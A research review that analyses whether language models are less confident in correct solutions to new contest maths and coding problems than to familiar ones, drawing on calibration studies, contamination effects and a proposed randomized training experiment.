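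## Are correct solutions to new maths and coding problems trusted less?

Published results give little sign that models are less confident in their solutions to new problems. Models usually solve fewer problems in a new mathematics contest than in an old one but often stay almost as confident, so overconfidence is the more common fault. However, these results combine right and wrong answers. No published study appears to compare models' confidence in correct solutions to contest problems published before and after their training, although some researchers have the data to do so.

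### Why new contests can serve as new problems

Contest organisers check that their problems are original, and the date of each contest is public. If a model finished training before that date, its training data can't include the official problems or their solutions. In most of the contests that Balunovic and colleagues use for MathArena, each problem has one final answer, so a program can check the model's answer.

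They also found strong signs that many models had trained on the 2024 AIME. To allow for differences in difficulty between years, they compared the models with human contestants. A model that matches a certain percentile of contestants in 2025 should match about the same percentile in 2024. Many models scored higher in 2024 than expected from their 2025 percentile, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest that is probably rarer in training data.

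The 2025 AIME isn't entirely new either, because 8 of its problems have similar versions online. The same search found only one such problem in HMMT 2025. HMMT 2025 is therefore a cleaner set of new problems, though the AIME has a larger difference in familiarity between years.

Models are less accurate on new contests. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that all nine models they tested did worse on the 2025 AIME than on those from 1983 to 2024. Scores for written proofs also drop. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.02 on contests before its cutoff and 2.59 on later ones, and two other models also did better on the earlier contests. These drops would justify some loss of confidence.

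### What one model's results imply

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report accuracy and calibration on two successive years of the AIME and of the AMC, the easier contest students take to qualify for the AIME. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model stated its confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer.

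They don't give its average confidence on each contest, but it can be inferred from the ECE. If the model is overconfident in every group of answers that the ECE compares, then

average confidence = accuracy + ECE.

If the model is underconfident in some groups, this sum is too high. Ma and colleagues also report the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident groups, the positive calibration error (PCE). The remainder, ECE − PCE, comes from underconfident groups, so in general

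average confidence = accuracy + PCE − (ECE − PCE).

For the 2025 AIME, the ECE and PCE are both 0.593, so the model was overconfident in every group and its average confidence was 0.283 + 0.593 = 0.876. For the 2024 AIME, the second formula gives an average confidence of 0.400 + 0.510 − 0.005 = 0.905.

| Contest | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 0.720 | 0.277 | 0.259 | 0.961 |
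| AMC 2024 | 0.589 | 0.370 | 0.350 | 0.919 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.400 | 0.515 | 0.510 | 0.905 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.283 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.876 |

In both contests, accuracy fell by 12 or 13 percentage points from one year to the next, but confidence fell by only 3 or 4. The implied figures are approximate because the published values contain some errors. In several other rows of the same table, the PCE exceeds the ECE, which is impossible by definition.

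These averages include both correct and incorrect answers, and most of the answers were incorrect in both years. The model attempted each year's 30 AIME problems four times, so its accuracy corresponds to 48 correct answers out of 120 in 2024 and 34 out of 120 in 2025.

The averages limit how far confidence in right answers can have fallen. The AUROC was 0.556 in 2024 and 0.568 in 2025, so right answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than wrong ones. If average confidence was also at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones, the average for right answers was at least 0.876 in 2025. It can't have been above 1 in 2024, so it fell by at most 0.124 and may not have fallen at all.

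That difference may not be a familiarity gap, because the model may have seen both the 2024 and the 2025 problems. Students took the two 2025 AIME exams on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which tests models for contamination, treats these problems as newer than the Qwen2.5 models but not newer than Qwen3. Only the 2026 AIME is certain to be new to Qwen3-8B, and Ma and colleagues did not use it.

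### A control for which both contests are new

Ma and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff is December 2023 according to *ExeCRE* (2026), a paper on checking generated code. The 2024 and 2025 AIMEs both took place after that date, so familiarity can't easily explain a difference in the model's confidence between them.

Before any extra training, Llama got 3.3% of its answers right on the 2024 problems, with an ECE of 0.710, and none right on the 2025 problems, with an ECE of 0.645. Because every 2025 answer was wrong, the model was overconfident in every group, and its average confidence equalled the ECE of 0.645. Its average confidence on the 2024 problems was between 0.677 and 0.743. The upper limit is accuracy plus ECE, and the lower limit allows for the few right answers having been in underconfident groups.

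Llama's confidence thus fell by between 0.03 and 0.10 from one new contest to another. Qwen's fell by 0.03, so a change of that size needs no explanation based on familiarity. The 2025 problems may have been harder, or the difference may be chance, since each contest has only 30 problems. (Ma and colleagues don't specify how they measured Llama's confidence, so its level may not be comparable with Qwen's.)

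The AMC gives a better comparison of familiar and new problems for Llama. The 2023 contest took place in November 2023, only weeks before Llama's cutoff, and the 2024 contest took place a year later. By the same reasoning, Llama's average confidence was between 0.55 and 0.72 on the first and between 0.59 and 0.75 on the second, so it did not clearly fall. But the 2023 problems may barely appear in the training data because they were so recent. Llama also solved fewer than 10% of the problems in each year.

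### When training makes a gap likely

Some methods of improving calibration should make a model less confident in correct solutions to problems it rarely solves. Ma and colleagues developed one such method, DCPO, which rewards the model separately for its answer and for its stated confidence. During training, the model attempts each problem eight times. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between that attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight attempts that were right.

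If seven of the eight attempts at a problem are right, the target for each right answer is (1 + 7/8) / 2 = 0.94. If two are right, the target for each right answer is (1 + 2/8) / 2 = 0.625. A model that learned these targets perfectly would have a familiarity gap whenever it solved new problems less reliably than familiar ones.

With DCPO, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 41.6% on the 2024 AIME and 28.3% on the 2025 AIME. Its average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, appears to have fallen more, from about 60% to 41%. It was still overconfident on the 2025 problems, by about 13 percentage points. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on the 2025 problems, with an AUROC of 0.951 compared with 0.914 on the 2024 ones.

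### Whether a model reaches an answer

In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) examined whether a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, finishes its reasoning within 10,000 tokens per problem. The model's cutoff is July 2024, so the 2025 AIME was new to it, although similar versions of problems were already online.

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
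| Problems | 200 | 30 |
| Share of runs that finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy of finished runs | 90.3% | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Accuracy of unfinished runs | 6.6% | 0% (0 of 19) |

Whether a run finishes can help a user decide whether to trust its answer, as confidence can, but it isn't a measure of confidence. If a finished run counts as a confidence of 1 and an unfinished one as 0, right answers average 112/117 = 0.96 on the older problems and 1 on the new ones. This is weak evidence against a familiarity gap, because an unfinished run seldom contains a final answer and so is unlikely to be right.

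The results are more useful as evidence of how much confidence a finished answer deserves. Overall accuracy was 58.5% on the older problems and 36.7% on the new ones, but the difference came from runs that never finished. In this sample, it would have been a mistake to trust finished answers much less because the problems were new.

However, the sample is very small. Even if finished runs on new problems were right only 76% of the time, all 11 would be right in about one sample in 20.

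The older problems in the comparison were also easier. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, the model finished only 18 of the 59 that came last in their exam papers, where the hardest problems usually are. It got all 18 right and the other 41 wrong, almost the same pattern as on the 2025 AIME. The model may therefore have finished few of the new problems because they were hard. Oladri and colleagues also made the model choose the most probable token at every step, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition.

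### Reasoning models' stated confidence

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to solve each 2024 and 2025 AIME problem five times and state their confidence as a percentage. They published combined results for the two years. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 |
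| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 |

The reasoning models were much better calibrated, mostly because they solved more problems. Average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, which is between 0.80 and 0.90 for all four. Separately, the reasoning models' higher AUROCs mean that their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

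R1's July 2024 cutoff falls between the two contests, which would make it ideal for measuring the familiarity gap, but the published results combine the contests. R1's AUROC still limits how low it can have rated its correct solutions to the new problems. R1 got about 204 of its 300 answers right (68%). At most 150 of these were to 2024 problems, so about 54 or more were to 2025 problems.

Suppose that all 150 answers to 2024 problems were right and had higher confidence than every wrong answer. To produce the published AUROC, the 54 right answers to 2025 problems would need higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer 78% of the time, since (150 × 1 + 54 × 0.78) / 204 = 0.942. This 78% is a minimum, and it would be higher if R1 solved fewer of the 2024 problems.

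So R1 generally had more confidence in its correct solutions to new problems than in its wrong answers. But it may have had less confidence in those correct solutions than in its correct solutions to older problems. The AUROC could be just as high if its average confidence were 0.80 for correct solutions to new problems and 0.95 for correct solutions to older ones. Zeng and colleagues could find out by splitting their 300 answers by year and correctness.

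Other results suggest that R1 is unusual. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of mathematics problems. Except for OpenAI's models and those trained to state their confidence accurately, models were about as accurate when their confidence was low as when it was high. Such a model would be about as confident in wrong new solutions as in correct ones.

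Findings also conflict on how reinforcement learning affects calibration. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained with it were better calibrated, but Ma and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-8B more overconfident on the 2024 AIME. Response length may partly explain the difference, since Zeng's models wrote up to 32,000 tokens per problem, while Ma's training limited responses to 3,000.

### Coding problems with known dates

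Programs are easy to check by running tests, and LiveCodeBench dates each of its problems, which come from the contest sites LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder. But later contests tend to be harder, so accuracy would be lower on later problems even if no model had seen any of the problems.

Zhang and Stadie control for this with models whose cutoffs come after the newest problem. Any change in these models' accuracy around another model's cutoff must come from the problems. If a model's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points after its cutoff and the control models' accuracy falls by 15 over the same period, only 5 points of the drop may be due to exposure.

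For a version of DeepSeek-V3, they estimated a difference of 5.1 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.3 to 11.5. They found larger differences at test dates in April and May 2024, before the model's actual cutoff in July, so they don't claim to have detected an effect of the cutoff.

The same subtraction would work for average confidence in correct programs, but no published study appears to have reported that confidence by date, using this method or any other. Zeng and colleagues left out coding because most of their models struggled to give both a program and a confidence level.

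Ma and colleagues come closest to testing this, with separate results for versions 5 and 6 of LiveCodeBench. Before extra training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was slightly lower on version 6 than on version 5 (19.6% against 22.8%), but its implied average confidence was much lower (0.53 against 0.70). This is the largest drop in confidence relative to accuracy in any of these comparisons. After DCPO training, accuracy was again about three points lower on version 6 (28.3% against 31.4%), but confidence was nearly the same (0.52 against 0.50). Ma and colleagues don't specify the confidence measure or give the dates of the problems they used from each version, so it is unclear whether the problems' novelty contributed to the drop in confidence before training.

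Token probability may be a poor measure for such a test. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adjusted models' average token probabilities to match their accuracy more closely. For CodeLlama, this lowered the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But giving every program the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would have given almost the same score. CodeLlama's token probabilities therefore contained almost no information about which programs were right.

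A model's internal activations may be more informative. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a classifier trained on these activations was better calibrated than existing methods of adjusting confidence. The test used CALIBRI, a collection of programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote for LiveCodeBench problems, each labelled as correct or incorrect. Researchers could combine these labels with the problems' dates to get much of what they need to measure a familiarity gap for code.

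### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-written test mentioned earlier, has 2,500 questions. Scale Labs, which created it with the Center for AI Safety, uses stated confidence to calculate a calibration error for each model. In late November 2026, the three highest scores on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* were:

| Rank | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
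| 1 | 54.8% | 39 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 |

When the test first appeared in early 2025, models typically had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80. By April, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had reported much lower errors for those two models than for earlier ones. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a low error, as the second and third rows show.

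The error is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large differences between confidence and accuracy and is never smaller than the ECE. Average confidence can therefore be at most the accuracy plus this error. That limit is about 67% for the second model but 97% for the third, so the third may have been far more confident with the same accuracy.

These errors don't show how models treat new problems in general, because the organisers selected the questions for difficulty as well as novelty. They considered an exact-answer question only if several leading models had failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if those models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this stage. The organisers later removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

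Selecting questions that a model failed can make even a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 new questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the test organisers keep only the 200 it failed, its confidence on them is still 0.8 but its accuracy is zero. Later models with different weaknesses should be less affected, but those that make the same mistakes will look worse than they would on a random set of new questions.

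Mistakes in the official answers make models look more overconfident, because a confident, correct answer is then marked wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that around 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

Most of the questions have been public since 2025, so they may not be new to models trained later. This could make the test more useful for measuring the familiarity gap, because Scale Labs also created a private set of equal quality and difficulty. If a model trained on the public questions had less confidence in its right answers to the private ones, difficulty would be unlikely to explain the difference. Scale Labs doesn't publish results for the private set.

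## Is the effect due to novelty or to difficulty?

No published experiment can yet answer this question. New problems are often harder than familiar ones, and models tend to be less sure of their answers to hard problems even when those answers are right. A familiarity gap could therefore appear even if novelty had no effect on confidence. Difficulty can also hide an effect of novelty, because confidence usually falls less than accuracy as problems get harder. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that randomizes which problems a model sees in training.

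### Correct answers to hard problems

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* compares several signs of a model's uncertainty with problem difficulty, using 500 problems from each of two public mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. Eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answered all the problems. For each model, the difficulty of a problem is the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. Including the model's own mistakes would automatically create a correlation between its uncertainty and difficulty.

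The researchers reworded each problem in seven ways that kept its answer, for example by reordering the premises or translating the text into Chinese. A model's disagreement is the share of the 21 pairs of rewordings on which its answers differ, counting a missing answer as a difference. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to a problem about complex numbers that six of the eight models got wrong. On the seven rewordings, it answered E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. The E answers form one matching pair and the A answers form three, so the other 17 pairs differ and the disagreement is 17/21 = 0.81.

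The spread of sampled answers is closely related to sampling agreement. The model answers the unchanged problem seven more times, and the researchers calculate the entropy of its answers, which is 0 if all seven are the same and 0.68 if they split four to three between two answers. Solution length is the number of tokens the model writes, which may reflect effort or just wordiness. Token uncertainty is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the whole response, so tokens in routine wording count as much as those in the final answer.

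The table gives each signal's average rank correlation with difficulty, which would be 1 if both put the problems in the same order and 0 if they were unrelated.

| Signal | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Spread of sampled answers | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Solution length | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The figures for rewordings and sampled answers come from only four models per collection, but they show that difficulty alone could explain a difference in confidence between correct answers to old and new problems. If disagreement across rewordings rises linearly with difficulty, and the correctly solved new problems are one standard deviation harder than the old ones, disagreement would be about half a standard deviation higher on the new problems even if novelty had no effect.

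Token uncertainty correlates only weakly with difficulty. This may be because it depends little on difficulty, which could make it the best measure for testing novelty, or just because it is noisy, in which case it would also respond weakly to novelty.

Some of the extra uncertainty on hard problems is justified. A model that solves a problem in one wording but fails in most others was probably lucky the first time, especially on HARP problems like the example above, which has only five answer options.

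The models also estimated their chance of solving each problem before attempting it. Their stated doubt correlated with difficulty at 0.39 on HARP and 0.29 on E2H-AMC, across right and wrong answers together. In Akimitsu's test with unpublished economics problems, models recognised the hardest problems as hard, but their difficulty ratings of the rest barely followed their own success rates. Researchers who want to match old and new problems by difficulty therefore can't rely on a model's own ratings.

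The failure rates in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* may also partly reflect familiarity, since both problem collections, HARP and E2H-AMC, are public. The failure rates had a correlation of only 0.35 with human difficulty labels on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC, so something besides difficulty for humans affects which problems models fail. The researchers did not measure whether familiarity contributes.

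Failure rates from so few models are also imprecise. The researchers split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the groups' difficulty rankings. The median correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. Matching old and new problems on such a noisy measure could still leave the new ones harder, and the effect of that extra difficulty would look like an effect of novelty.

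### How difficulty can hide an effect of novelty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 models on six question sets, following a preregistered plan. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were overconfident on hard sets and mostly underconfident on easy ones. For example, GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence and 36% accuracy on logic puzzles from an American law school admission test. OpenAI's o3 averaged 76% confidence and 98% accuracy on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

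Because those sets differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year of the truth was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

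Confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the actual probability rose by 82. The same pattern is well known in people. Michael and colleagues explain it as regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The pattern is much stronger in some models than in others. The researchers measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusts fully and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the other six averaged 0.73. However, LifeEval questions are hard because nobody can know when a particular person will die. Reasoning models may adjust less well when a problem is hard because they might make a mistake, as in mathematics.

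This pattern can mislead. Suppose a model's confidence on a problem is 0.3 plus half its success rate on problems of that kind, minus 0.1 if the problem is new. For simplicity, its confidence doesn't otherwise depend on whether its answer is right.

| Problems | Success rate | Confidence | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Familiar, hard | 0.3 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
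| New, easy | 0.9 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| New, hard | 0.3 | 0.35 | +0.05 |

If a study compares easy familiar problems with hard new ones, the familiarity gap is 0.40, but only 0.10 of it comes from novelty. Calibration gives the opposite impression, because the model is underconfident on the familiar problems and overconfident on the new ones. If the study instead compares hard familiar problems, such as famous olympiad questions, with easy new exercises, the gap is −0.20, so the model appears more confident on new problems even though novelty lowers its confidence. Only comparisons at equal success rates give the correct figure of 0.10.

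The contest results are open to the same doubt. Qwen3-8B was more overconfident on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one. That doesn't rule out that novelty lowers the model's confidence, because a model that adjusts poorly to difficulty could be overconfident on the 2025 problems either way.

Michael and colleagues also checked whether the models' memory of the public life tables could explain their LifeEval results. A keyword search flagged 76% of the 8,261 responses as possibly drawing on the tables, which was clearly too many. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning in each response used specific values from the tables. It found no evidence of this in 4,188 responses, and in those the models were still overconfident on harder questions.

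This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on recall, but the check has two weaknesses. A model can use a remembered value without writing it down, and the filter changed the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 70B's average chance of success was 53.5% on all its questions and 66.3% on those that passed the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 53.8% to 42.9%, with only 35 responses left. Removing items that look memorised can therefore change the average difficulty of the set, which a test of novelty needs to keep constant.

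### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would extend the design of Sun and colleagues, who trained two versions of a model on different halves of a test:

1. Write a few thousand problems with answers that a program can check, and keep them private. Estimate their difficulty from repeated attempts by a model that has seen none of them.
2. Pair problems of the same type and similar difficulty, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair goes into set A and which into set B.
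3. Train two versions of a model on the same data, adding set A for one version and set B for the other.
4. Have both versions attempt every problem 20 times, and record whether each answer is right along with all four measures of confidence.
5. Compare the two versions' confidence on problems that both solve.

The coin toss prevents any systematic difference in difficulty, subject or length between seen and unseen problems, and the pairing guards against chance imbalances. Each problem is familiar to one version of the model and new to the other. If one version is generally more confident, averaging the effect of exposure over sets A and B cancels that difference.

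This design measures only familiarity with particular problems. To measure familiarity with a type of problem, researchers would have to assign whole types at random. They could also add some problems without their solutions, as Yax and colleagues did with their puzzles, to separate familiarity with a question from knowledge of its answer.

### Seeing a problem changes which answers are right

Keeping only correct answers partly undoes the random assignment, because a model solves some problems only if it has seen them. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they study the quality of life of surviving patients. If a treatment saves the sickest patients, the treated survivors may be in worse health on average than the untreated survivors, even if the treatment harmed nobody. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that comparing survivors then means comparing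 two different populations.

*Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) divides patients into those who would survive either way, only with treatment, only without it, or not at all. Problems can be divided the same way. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model gets 40 right whether or not it has seen them, 30 right only if it has seen them, none right only if it hasn't, and 30 wrong either way. Exposure doesn't affect its confidence in the first 40, which is 0.80 either way.

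If the model's confidence in the other 30 correct answers is 0.95, its average for seen problems is (40 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.95) / 70 = 0.86. The average for unseen problems is 0.80, so exposure appears to raise confidence by 0.06. If the model's confidence in those 30 answers is instead 0.60, the average for seen problems is 0.71, and exposure appears to lower confidence by 0.09.

The solution is to compare only the problems that the model gets right either way:

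effect = E[confidence if seen − confidence if unseen | right in both cases].

In a medical trial, researchers normally can't tell which patients belong to this group because, as *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) explains, they observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. Methods such as those in *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) therefore calculate a range in which the effect must lie. With two versions of a model, researchers can come close to observing both outcomes for every problem.

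Comparing versions of a model that have and haven't seen a problem in training doesn't perfectly separate novelty from difficulty, because success also varies by chance between training runs and between attempts. A model might solve a problem 95% of the time after seeing it and 40% of the time otherwise. Both versions could get it right on one attempt, but the version that had seen it would be justified in expressing higher confidence. The fairest comparison is therefore between problems that both versions solve reliably, for example in at least 18 of 20 attempts.

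One drawback of this rule is that sampling agreement would be at least 0.9 for both versions by design, so the result would depend on stated confidence, P(True) and token probability. The rule also excludes hard problems, on which novelty might matter most. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* gives the alternative to restricting the group, which is to use a measure that exists for every answer. For hard problems, researchers could use one such measure, confidence minus correctness, to test whether exposure raises confidence by more than it raises accuracy.

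The experiment would need a manageable number of problems. Yu and Zhou found that confidence dropped by 0.025 when symbols replaced everyday words and the model's answers stayed right. Suppose novelty has an equally small effect, and the difference between the two versions' confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 across problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.025)² ≈ 500 problems that both versions solve reliably. If 40% of all problems qualify, they would need to start with about 1,250.

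### The Hubble models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design with pairs of open models. The standard model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" model learned from the same text plus some additions, including test questions with their correct answers. Each question was added 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The researchers left out test questions that already appeared word for word in the web text, so the number of exact copies is known.

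In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. The same number of copies had less effect in models trained on 500 billion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter model forgot material that appeared only in the first quarter of its training. A test of familiarity therefore has to vary whether, when and how often a problem appears in the training data.

Exposure can also make answers worse. On WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a sentence refers to, the perturbed models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. A model may therefore solve some problems only if it hasn't seen them, and a method that assumes exposure never hurts could lead to the wrong conclusion.

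*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the two largest Hubble models to measure how much leaked questions inflate test scores. "Spiking" means deliberately adding some test questions to the training data a known number of times. The paper simulates tests of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked, and uses the standard model's answers to calculate what the score would have been without the leak. The table gives the typical error in the uncorrected score on MMLU.

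| Leaked questions | Copies | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 |

These errors show roughly how serious the selection problem is. With 30% of the questions leaked, the score can rise by at most 30 points, so an error of 29.2 means that nearly all the hard leaked questions changed from wrong to right. The model would have answered nearly all the easy ones correctly without the leak. When the leaks were random and heavy, about 13.1/30 = 44% of the leaked questions changed from wrong to right. A simple comparison of confidence in correct answers would include all of these questions in the familiar group and none in the new group.

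Removing questions that look memorised is not enough. Giving such questions less weight cut the error from 13.1 to 6.4 points when many random questions had leaked, but only from 29.2 to 22.3 points when the hard questions had leaked, because the remaining questions were too easy. Also predicting whether the model would have answered each leaked question correctly without the leak reduced the two errors to 1.8 and 15.4 points. A study of confidence that simply discarded suspicious questions would also be left with questions that were too easy if the hard ones had leaked.

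A detector would also miss many familiar questions. The best practical one was perfect for MMLU questions with 64 or more copies in the training data, but for those with a single copy its AUROC was only 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Researchers can reliably study questions that a model has seen only a few times only if they know which questions were in the training data.

Neither study compared confidence in correct answers, but anyone could now do so without training a model. They could select heavily copied MMLU questions that both models in a pair answer correctly, and measure the difference between the probabilities the models give to the correct option. Subtracting the same difference for questions with no copies would remove any general difference between the two models.

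The result would be only a first indication. The inserted questions came with their answers, so some of the added confidence would be justified. With four options per question, some correct answers would be lucky guesses. The Hubble models were not further trained to follow instructions, so their stated confidence and P(True) would probably mean little.

These models also could not show what happens with difficult mathematics. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 GPU hours, and it scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Researchers without a large developer's budget could instead add private problems to the later training of a strong open model. That would test the effect of recent exposure on a model that can solve hard problems, but not the effect of exposure during the first and largest stage of training.

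## Why might a model's confidence depend on familiarity?

A model can judge whether it is likely to be right from the question alone or by examining its answer. Familiarity mainly affects the first judgement, because a model may recognise a problem or a name without knowing whether its answer is right. Several experiments suggest that models rely heavily on the question, and researchers have traced how this works inside a model for people's names. Nobody appears to have done the same for mathematics problems, so recognition is a plausible but unproven cause of a familiarity gap there.

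### What the question and the answer each reveal

In the earlier example, a model solves 80% of familiar problems and 30% of new ones. If it bases its confidence only on the question, that confidence should be 0.8 for a familiar problem and 0.3 for a new one. If it also checks its answer, for example by substituting numbers or solving the problem another way, it has evidence about that particular answer.

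Let p be the chance of success judged from the question, and suppose the check passes a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right once it has passed are

p / (1 − p) × a / b.

| Basis of the judgement | Familiar problem | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Passed a check with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Passed a check with a = 0.99, b = 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.98 |

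Checking an answer well almost removes the difference in confidence between familiar and new problems. A model could therefore show a large difference just because it checks its answers badly or not at all, even if it doesn't particularly distrust new problems.

### Predicting success from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) and also trained models to predict success before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict the share it would get right, a prediction they called P(IK), for "I know". They then tested it on tasks not used in this training. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually got right from the rest.

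| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained predictor did better than chance on every task, but its confidence on the other tasks was often wrong, and mostly too low. On story completion, it gave uniformly low scores. These errors don't show underconfidence about new material, because the language model had already trained on plenty of stories and code. Only the prediction task was new. The direction of the error also depended on the predictor's training examples, since the predictor trained on four tasks was overconfident on GSM8K.

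P(IK) did respond to useful information. It was 18% for a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question. Hints towards the solution of a mathematics problem also raised it, although misleading hints partly fooled the model.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question correctly, reflects what that model knows or just how hard the question is. It compares two models of equal size with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only it got right and 0.409 on those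 that only A got right. P(IK) therefore reflected each model's own knowledge, but only weakly.

### How much an outsider can predict

A predictor of a model's mistakes can do well without any information about the model. If a model is good at science and bad at history, recognising the subject is enough to predict many of its mistakes. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measures how much such shortcuts help.

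One study trained a small classifier to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer a factual question correctly. Its input was LLaMA's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally, at the point where the answer begins. A second classifier was trained on the same outcomes, with input from sBERT, a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a question into a numerical summary. sBERT has no access to LLaMA and stores few facts, so the second classifier has to work from the question's subject, form and wording. The second classifier's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

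| Question set | AUROC from sBERT (AQE) | AUROC from LLaMA's hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, tested on new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, tested on new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, a classifier that could not read LLaMA's internal state predicted LLaMA's success almost as well as one that could. Both scores fell sharply when the test questions came from subjects the classifiers had not trained on. Much of the apparent self-knowledge therefore came from learning which subjects LLaMA was good at.

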